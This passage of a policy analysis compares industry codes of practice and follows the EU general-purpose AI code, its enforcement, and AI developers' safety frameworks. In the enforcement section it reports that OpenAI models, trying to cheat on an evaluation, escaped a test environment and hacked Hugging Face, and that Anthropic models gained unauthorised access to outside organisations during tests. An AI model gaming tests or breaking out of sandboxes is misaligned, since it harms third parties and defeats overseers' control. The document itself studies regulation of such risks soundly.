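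The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st meeting of the Special Group* (2023) record a tentative signing date of 11 February 2025. The largest platforms, whose signatures mattered most, were not in the group. The Commission wanted to give all 19 services it had designated under the DSA a chance to contribute, but decided that this was too many for one group and asked trade associations to represent them.

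No signed code or public draft had appeared by December 2026. The missed signing date is better evidence that the code has stalled than the silence Interface noted in 2025. According to the minutes, members were told not to discuss the meetings with the press, and the group's detailed workings were to stay private, so some silence was expected. The European Commission (2023) expected the group to operate until signatories adopted the code, so the group has no end date that would show whether the code has been abandoned.

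*First evaluation of the European strategy for a better internet for kids* (Verdoodt, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) summarises workshops in which 59 experts discussed the Commission's strategy. Participants pointed out that the code had "yet to be fully realised", and that its overlap with planned guidelines under Article 28 had confused even specialists.

Those guidelines took over much of the code's purpose. In *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), the European Commission commits to using them as a "significant and meaningful benchmark" when it applies Article 28, although following them does not automatically mean compliance. They cover all but the smallest platforms that minors can use, without requiring platforms to sign up. A DSA code, by contrast, may count in a signatory's favour but does not limit the Commission's discretion.

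There is little sign that the group's work went into the guidelines. The Commission says it prepared them using desk research, workshops, a consultation and focus groups with children in seven member states, but does not mention the special group. The code might also have covered more services. Members had discussed including every kind of digital service that children use, and the video games industry was represented, whereas Article 28 applies only to online platforms. After the guidelines came out, 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online, urged the Commission to continue with the code.

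The code has stalled, and no binding rule has replaced it, because Article 28 was already law when the drafting began and the guidelines are not binding. A binding replacement may follow. On 17 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that it would bar children under 13 from having social media accounts and limit those under 15 to restricted accounts linked to a parent's. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, adds that platforms would have to build safety into the design of their services, which was the subject of the code. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

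### Deadlines, powers, targets and technical agreement

The table compares the cases on four factors that might explain each code's outcome. The entries describe the period when each code was being prepared or was in force, and some are matters of judgement.

| Case | Fixed deadline | Regulator able to write the rule | Measurable target | Agreement on the technical answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
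| Australia, accepted online safety codes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Enforceable codes from December 2023 |
| Australia, two refused drafts | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, on detection | Binding standards from December 2024 |
| Australia, disinformation | No | No | No | No | Still voluntary |
| UK, connected devices | No | No | Yes, for three guidelines | Yes, for those three | Three duties from April 2024 |
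| EU, phone chargers | Yes | Partly, from 2014 | Yes | Mostly, except for Apple | Directive with a new connector |
| EU, cloud switching | Yes | No | Weak | No | Data Act |
| EU, children's design | Tentative | Guidelines only | Planned | No | Unfinished |

Deadlines alone explain little about whether a code becomes enforceable or stalls. The cloud industry roughly met its deadline, but few providers adopted its codes, while the dates for the EU's advertising code passed without a draft. A deadline seems to matter more when missing it has consequences. In Australia, an association that submitted a weak draft could expect the regulator to write the rule itself.

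That power comes closest to explaining whether binding rules followed quickly. Every sector in Australia's first phase had binding rules about three and a half years after the work began. But the charger case shows that a power has little effect if companies don't expect the regulator to use it. A 2014 directive let the Commission decide which kinds of devices had to work with common chargers, but it kept seeking a voluntary deal and finally asked the legislature for a more detailed law.

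Whether a target is measurable helps explain which parts of a code lawmakers kept. An inspector can check in minutes whether two baby monitors have the same default password, but would need much longer to decide whether their software is well protected. The British government made it a duty to avoid shared default passwords and left out the software protection requirement. A clear target can also go out of date, as micro-USB did.

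A lack of technical agreement mattered in both the Australian and the children's cases. The Australian industry would not commit all its messaging and storage services to detection, so the regulator had to decide. In the children's case, the Commission itself was not ready to decide on age verification, one of the hardest questions. An official told the European Parliament that the guidelines had "deliberately" left it vague because neither the technology nor the politics was ready, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers press Commission on child safety*. A drafting group of trade associations and charities was unlikely to settle the question either.

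Seven rows are too few to separate these causes. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations never occur in the table. The two rows on Australian online safety also share a law and a regulator. The table includes only codes that failed, stopped or gave way to law, so it leaves out any code that worked so well that nobody proposed a law.

### Whether codes delay law or prepare it

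Critics argue that codes delay binding rules, and defenders reply that codes are a way to work out what those rules should contain. The charger agreement is the strongest example for the critics. Phones did not have to have a common port until more than 15 years after the agreement, and for seven of those years the agreement had lapsed and the Commission had not proposed a law. In 2018, about a fifth of the phones sold in the EU still came with Apple's connector.

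The delay had one benefit. A law passed in 2009 would probably have required micro-USB, and USB-C did not exist until 2014. This only partly justifies the delay, because a law can include a quick way to change the connector, as the 2022 directive does.

Australia's experience gives a rough estimate of how long a failed draft can delay binding rules. The standards for messaging and storage took effect just under 19 months after the regulator refused the industry's drafts. If the regulator had started writing them when the Online Safety Act came into force in January 2022, and had worked at the same speed, they would have applied from about August 2023, 16 months earlier than they did. The actual delay was probably shorter, because the regulator would have had to write rules for eight sectors at once, without the industry's drafts to build on.

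The British device code is the best case for the defenders, since all three legal duties came from it. But those duties reflect less than a quarter of its guidelines and took effect five and a half years after the code. The cloud codes contributed less text to the law but may have provided evidence for it. Providers showed little interest in codes that mostly required disclosure, which made it easier to argue for limits on time and price. But lawmakers had to wait for that evidence, so the codes also delayed the law.

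The children's code offers little support for either side. It is not known to have supplied any text, and Article 28 applied whether or not the group finished the code. The Commission might have issued its guidelines sooner without trying a code first, but it might have needed the time anyway.

These cases disprove both claims in their strongest form. Codes don't always supply the content of later laws, since the charger directive requires a different connector and the main limits in the Data Act are new. They also don't always stop officials from proposing legislation, since the Commission proposed the Data Act before its review of the cloud codes was due. The average delay a code causes is harder to estimate because it depends on what lawmakers would have done without one. In 2018 EU lawmakers chose to encourage cloud-switching codes when they could have created a right to switch. If a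 majority would have voted for the right at the time, that choice delayed it for business customers by more than six years. Otherwise, it caused no delay.

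## The general-purpose AI code and its first months of enforcement

Companies agreed on the phone-charger and cloud-switching codes years before a law covered either subject. The EU's general-purpose AI code, by contrast, appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The EU had already adopted the AI Act in 2024, so AI developers could not prevent a law by signing the code. They had to decide whether signing was a cheaper or safer way to prove that they complied with the Act.

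### Three chapters by outside experts

The code's Transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and its Copyright chapter sets out how a provider can meet its duty to have a copyright policy. Both chapters are for every provider. The Safety and Security chapter is for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Under the Act, systemic risks are large-scale harms such as biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI.

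Thirteen independent experts drafted the text (World Internet Conference, 2025), and nearly 1,000 participants contributed (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks but finished before 2 August, when the Commission could have started writing common rules itself.

The experts had published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's 16 safety commitments with what leading companies already did. The final chapter has ten commitments, but it is not necessarily weaker, because the experts merged some of the earlier ones. Outside evaluation of models, for example, lost its own commitment but stayed in the text as part of risk analysis.

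A more important change concerned large-scale illegal discrimination, which providers were to assess as a risk under the second draft but which the third draft moved to a list of further risks to consider. The introduction to the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI risk) has republished, acknowledges "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

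IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, recommended the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". This is in tension with the Commission's description of the code as the work of independent experts, but both can be true. Providers could argue for softer wording, but they did not draft the code, so they could not keep a demand out by refusing to write it, as the platforms that drafted the 2018 disinformation code could.

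### One commitment, from duty to evidence

Article 55 of the Act obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Commitment 8 of the code concerns who inside the company is responsible for this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains the commitment's three measures. The last column of the table shows what a hypothetical provider might offer as evidence.

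| Measure | What the provider must do | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance | A board committee oversees, the head of research owns the risks, a risk officer monitors them, and internal auditors check the process |
| 8.2 | Give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power | Budgets, staff lists and records of computing time |
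| 8.3 | Promote a healthy risk culture | Staff surveys and a log of concerns that employees raised |

The provider must also describe the allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, which Commitment 1 requires every signatory of the chapter to create, implement and update (text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). An official can therefore compare the description with what the company does.

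Suppose the internal auditors report to the head of research, who wants to release a new model on time. The framework looks complete because it names someone for all four responsibilities, but the head of research both owns the risks and controls the people who check them. The official can ask the provider to separate those roles. A "healthy risk culture" is much harder to verify, because even a good organisation chart can't prove that anyone would have stopped a dangerous test.

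The code has few numerical targets, though it does give signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Elsewhere it mostly relies on a standard that changes over time. In the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

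This lets the code become stricter without a new version. If a better way to test models for hacking ability becomes standard next year, signatories will have to use it or show that they don't need it. However, the few companies with the most advanced models largely determine the state of the art, so if all of them test badly, the code's standard stays low.

### Who signed, and which chapters

The European Commission's list of September 2026 was the latest known in December. Providers fall into four groups.

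| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and 13 others: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

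Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on the first day. A later list from the European Commission had 28 names besides xAI, and the current one has 21, with eight names gone and one added. None of the eight, which included Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, was a leading model developer, so the code still covers the same leading developers. Some of the eight may have found that the duties did not apply to them, since a company that only uses another firm's model is not a model provider.

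Google signed the code but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI must now show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

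A company might sign one chapter and refuse another because the extra measures in each would cost it different amounts. Suppose that proving compliance with the copyright duties costs a provider 5 by its own methods and 2 under the code. If the copyright chapter also requires measures that the provider thinks the Act does not demand, and these cost 4, following the code costs 6 in total, so the provider doesn't sign that chapter. If it already does most of what the safety chapter requires, the extra cost there is small, so it signs.

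Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign is evidence against the strongest version of that claim. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had penalised Meta for refusing.

### From cooperation to formal questions

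Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls the year in between a grace period. Hill notes that enforcement starts a year later, in August 2027, for models already on the market in August 2025.

During the grace period the AI Office depended on providers' goodwill, with mixed results. In January 2026 Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that leading commercial developers had described their training data only broadly, although the Act requires a detailed summary. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model. When EU officials sought access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, a Commission spokesman pointed to the powers that would begin in August, according to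 IAPP. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

Two incidents in July 2026 then gave the AI Office its first hard cases. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models, trying to cheat on an evaluation, broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests meant to keep them away from real systems. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, according to Foo (2026).

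The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Borak (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen told Euractiv that copyright questions went to companies that had not published the training data form or had not answered informal requests. She said some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

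The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that a request is only a preliminary step. A company that ignores it can expect a second request, and then a fine if it still does not answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. In November the Commission asked them how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

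No sanction had followed by 6 December. That day, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

If the Commission goes further, a regulation in force since 10 August gives it strong powers. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and the computers that run it. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can order a provider to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. Providers get at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, according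 to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The AI Office has moved up the enforcement pyramid as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, from informal contacts to general requests and then to pointed questions for two companies. It is too early to say whether companies changed their conduct in response, and public hacking incidents also gave them reason to tighten security.

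### Whether signing made a difference

The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty on its page about the code, and added "increased trust" in its *General FAQ*. In August 2025 Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed all three chapters and still received the most detailed questions that any provider is known to have faced. Virkkunen did not mention signatures when she explained how the Commission chose recipients in August. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Signing may still help indirectly, since signatories that join the code's taskforce meet the AI Office there.

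Meta would make the most useful comparison with the two signatories, because it refused to sign and Borak names it among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. If the Commission published its requests, outsiders could see whether it asked Meta harder or easier questions than it asked them. The promise of smaller fines can't be tested until the Commission issues a fine.

The code may also influence companies that never signed it. Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply "with its three chapters another way". The Act sets a looser test, requiring only adequate means of complying with the Act itself. If officials organise their questions around the code's chapters, companies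 that refused to sign will still have to answer in the code's terms, which would make it a benchmark in practice for all providers.

### Tests before a model's release

The code can't resolve whether the Act covers the incidents. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin notes that lawyers told Euronews this exemption could cover the incidents. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

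OpenAI and Anthropic made this argument easier to make by signing the code. The Safety and Security chapter calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", which suggests that signatories should also assess risk before release. The Commission could cite this as evidence of what the two companies considered good practice. But a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of a law, so a court would have to decide from the Act alone whether the duty applies.

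The outcome may also depend on which models were being tested. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two that hacked Hugging Face. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on the EU market at the time.

If the companies won, the code's rules on testing before release would have little legal support. That would be a serious gap, because developers often know least about a model's abilities when they first test them. If the Commission won, those rules would gain authority without any change to the code's text.

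### Taskforce, standards and staff

The code's text has not changed since July 2025, and no revised draft was known by December 2026. Under Article 56, the AI Office is to encourage reviews, especially as standards emerge, but the article sets no date for one. The lack of revision is weak evidence of stalling, because the disinformation code took almost four years to reach its second version.

Most signatories have joined a taskforce that the AI Office set up and chairs. Members discuss how to apply the code and can comment on draft guidance (Werner, 2026, *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). The taskforce is modelled on the disinformation code's taskforce, which missed its deadline for measuring how much disinformation circulates. The AI taskforce has to meet only once a year, which could be enough for a stable industry but is a long gap for a technology changing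 as rapidly as AI was in 2026. The AI Office can call more meetings and has promised to publish summaries that leave out commercial secrets.

The October report on Commitment 8 is a clearer sign of tightening. It interprets the text using the methods courts apply to EU law, looks at practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A provider that once needed only to say who was responsible can now expect questions about each item on the list. The report covers only one of the code's ten commitments, however, and it is advice that doesn't amend the code, so a provider may disagree with its reading.

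A harmonised standard should eventually replace the code, but none for general-purpose models was known by December 2026. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and that work ran late. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the main high-risk rules. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI in certain regulated products, August 2028.

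The duties for general-purpose models, by contrast, began on time. The code probably helped, because it gave providers something to follow while no standard existed. But the code was not the only difference, since the high-risk rules affect far more companies, many of which lobbied for a delay. The drawback of starting on time is that an interim code may stay in place for years without the presumption of conformity that a standard would bring.

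Enforcement also depends on staffing. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff before its powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that at the end of July the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These figures probably overlap, so they should not be added together.

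Forty specialists could examine a handful of advanced developers in some depth, but not more than 30 companies at once. They have help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models.

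Several non-profits and researchers argue in an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Experience with the disinformation code supports their concern, since for years nobody outside the platforms could check the companies' reports. The AI Office has the legal power to check providers' claims, but as of December it was not publicly known to have used its power to evaluate a model.

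### How far the earlier codes are a guide

The AI code most resembles the disinformation code in its form since July 2025, when signing became one way to address duties that already applied. It is much less like the 2018 version, which had no legal backing. The Australian codes are a useful third case because their regulator could write the rules itself.

| Question | General-purpose AI code | Disinformation code under the DSA | Australian online safety codes |
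|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | Independent experts | Platforms and other signatories | Trade associations |
| Can a company accept only part? | Yes, by chapter | Yes, by measure | No |
| How measurable is it? | A few deadlines, mostly qualitative duties | Many figures to report, few thresholds | Partly |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, with experts it appoints | Auditors whom the platforms choose and pay | The regulator |
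| What if the code is inadequate? | The Commission can write common rules | The Commission can bring cases under the DSA | The regulator can write a standard |

The earlier codes are most informative about partial signing. Google and Microsoft dropped fact-checking when audits approached, and xAI refused the copyright chapter before enforcement began. Each company kept the parts it found acceptable and left out those it considered excessive or legally risky. The AI code limits this selection because companies choose among three chapters instead of more than a hundred measures. A provider that dislikes one safety commitment has to weigh it against the benefits of the whole chapter. Some may conclude, as Meta did, that it is simpler not to sign at all.

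Like the earlier codes, the AI code lacks measurable targets. YouTube's auditor could count late responses to notices, but risk culture can't be measured that way. Judging by the British device code, lawmakers who later turn the AI code into binding rules will start with the few parts that an inspector can check quickly, such as incident deadlines, which may not be the parts that do most to prevent harm.

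The comparison is weaker on drafting. Bargaining theory still applies to each provider's decision to sign and to lobbying over the drafts, but companies could not simply trade their signatures for a weak text. Their preferences probably influenced the result anyway, because the experts had reason to avoid a text so strict that nobody would sign it.

Leaving the two codes also has different consequences. Most of the disinformation code's fact-checking promises have no counterpart in the DSA's text, so a platform that leaves that code keeps only a general duty to reduce systemic risks. Article 55 of the AI Act is more specific, so a provider that left the AI code would still have to evaluate and secure its models and report incidents. It would lose a convenient way of proving compliance, and much of the code's detail would no longer apply to it.

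Checks are also stricter, at least in law. Under the DSA, X could replace an auditor that had criticised it. Under the AI Act, a provider can object to an expert the Commission appoints, but it cannot choose a more lenient one. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. These rules remove the worst conflict of interest in the DSA audits. But DSA audits are annual, whereas the Commission decides whether and when to evaluate a model.

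### A second test: labelling AI-generated content

A second code under the same Act covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, and deepfakes have had to carry a label. Generated content also needs a machine-readable mark so that software can detect it. The code's first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

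That is more than eight times the number on the general-purpose code's list, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the labelling rules apply to many organisations that use AI to publish content, while few companies develop general-purpose models. Otherwise, a company outside the labelling code is in a similar position to one outside the general-purpose code. Wilson Sonsini advises businesses that don't join to document how their own measures meet the Act's requirements.

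The labelling code is a useful comparison because outsiders can easily test its results. Suppose researchers generate 1,000 images with a signatory's tool and find a readable mark in 980 of them, but after posting the images on social media and downloading them again, they find the mark in only 400. The tool would do well in a test on new images, but most people who saw the images online would have no mark to rely on. There is no equally simple test of whether a developer has reduced the risk of losing control of a model.

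Enforcement of the labelling rules is more divided. The AI Office enforces them when the same company provides both the AI system and its underlying model, and when a system is part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases, so a publisher in one country may face regular checks while a similar publisher elsewhere faces none. If signatories label content reliably even where checks are rare, the ease of measuring compliance may matter more than the regulator's powers. But labels are also cheap to add, which could explain the same result, so researchers would also need to examine whether signatories do the more expensive work of keeping marks readable after people edit or repost an image.

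## AI developers' own safety frameworks and the laws that refer to them

The EU's AI code requires signatories of its safety chapter to have a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. The leading developers already had one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May 2024. These frameworks began as self-regulation, since each company wrote its own text, judged its own compliance and could change the rules at any time. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York and Illinois will have similar laws from January 2027.

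### What a framework contains

In a safety framework, a company sets out its capability thresholds, how it tests for them, its safeguards, and who makes the decisions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The other three concern more advanced weapons of the same kinds, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research.

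Developers' safety frameworks rarely give a number for how much help from a model counts as "significant". Suppose a developer gives 40 science graduates a harmless laboratory-planning task and lets 20 of them use its model. Twelve of the assisted graduates succeed, compared with four of the others. The model clearly helps, but the developer must still decide whether the help is significant.

Anthropic's safeguards for the first weapons threshold include classifiers (software that detects dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model.

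Company insiders make the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case depends heavily on comparisons with rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must also approve. OpenAI's first framework set up a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before a model is broadly released, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. No regulator or outside evaluator has a veto under these frameworks.

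### The Seoul commitments

The research non-profit METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks for AI developers in 2023. Governments took it up at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

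The Seoul commitments fit the definition of a co-regulatory code because governments invited them, but nobody could penalise a company for breaking them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published after the deadline, counts twelve developers with a published policy. At least four of the 16 companies had therefore not published one, although this was the easiest promise to check.

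### From the first versions to the current ones

The table compares each company's first framework with the latest known in December 2026. "Tighter" means the company has promised more or made its promise easier to check, and "looser" means the opposite.

| Company | First version | Latest version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or release "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" | Recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone | Looser |
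| Anthropic | Specific lists of safeguards for each safety level | A "strong argument" that risk is low | Looser |
| Anthropic | No regular public report on overall risk | Risk reports "every 3-6 months" | Tighter |
| Anthropic | No compulsory public review by outsiders | "At least one external reviewer" for some heavily redacted reports | Tighter |
| OpenAI | No release above "medium" risk | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Looser |
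| OpenAI | Persuasion among four tracked risks | Persuasion left to other policies | Looser |
| OpenAI | Reports on capabilities | Separate "safeguards reports" as well | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind | An "exploratory" set of protocols | Approval of a safety case before broad release | Tighter |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels still under development | "Security Level 2+" against misuse | Tighter |
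| Google DeepMind | Separate treatment of autonomy and AI research | One domain for misalignment and AI research | Neutral |

Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules on when to stop and tightened those on what to publish. Anthropic has changed its rules the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, still described the policy as a public commitment to hold back dangerous models until adequate safeguards were in place. In the version of 24 February 2026, the company separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

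Anthropic (2026) said it revised its policy to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The current policy also cites a "collective action problem", in which developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses while others carry on. The company also found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid". Having to make a strong argument for safety can demand more of a developer than a fixed list does, but outsiders can check a list much more easily.

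The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changed the company's rule for releasing models less than it appears to. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported, but that limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the company could already have released a very capable model with strong enough protections. The new version replaced the fixed limit with a judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the new version has stronger requirements and clearer guidance. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found it better organised than the first but not "much of a commitment", because it didn't say how sure the company must be that safeguards work.

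OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger it poses meets five criteria, which The Decoder lists as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that the framework therefore covers only dangers that somebody has already named. A serious but gradual harm could also fail the test.

Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third version as the company's most comprehensive. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) then raised the security standard against misuse to cover insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers this an improvement but calls the new governance section "thin" because the company still relies on its own judgement.

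In three revisions to its safety framework, some of them small, Anthropic changed a rule when complying with it had become hard or was about to become compulsory, though each change had a defensible reason. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025 it narrowed the list of insiders that its next level of security had to stop, about a week before it activated that level. On 10 February 2026 it said that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research was becoming "increasingly difficult", and two weeks later it published a rewritten framework.

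### Clauses about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). It said that it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

Anthropic made its firmest promises conditional. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay such a model of its own until it can make a strong safety argument. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, but only if all those at the same level can make strong safety arguments themselves. If three rivals were about to reach that level and only two could make the argument, neither promise would apply. Anthropic says it would still "strongly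 consider" pausing, but it hasn't promised to.

In the second version of its framework, as summarised in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether rivals adopted similar ones. According to ConductAtlas, the company still says its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely.

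These clauses resemble TikTok's promise to work with fact-checkers provided that similar services did the same. The companies do face a collective action problem, but each judges for itself how careless its rivals are, and it profits from finding them careless enough for the clause to apply. Anthropic's rule that the board and the Trust must approve such reasoning is a modest safeguard.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the British research centre GovAI, concludes that it's better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't fulfil. GovAI also worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

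### What outside reviewers could check

Companies' published frameworks leave much open. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when they would pause development. The grades measure only the written frameworks, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly.

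In May 2026, METR (2026) went further by publishing a review of the evidence behind the automated research section of Anthropic's first risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

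The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), followed in August. It ran to 186 pages and disclosed that the company had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. Outsiders might never have learned of the gap if Anthropic had not required itself to report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the first outside review of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For a larger investigation between August and October, Anthropic provided METR with test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so.

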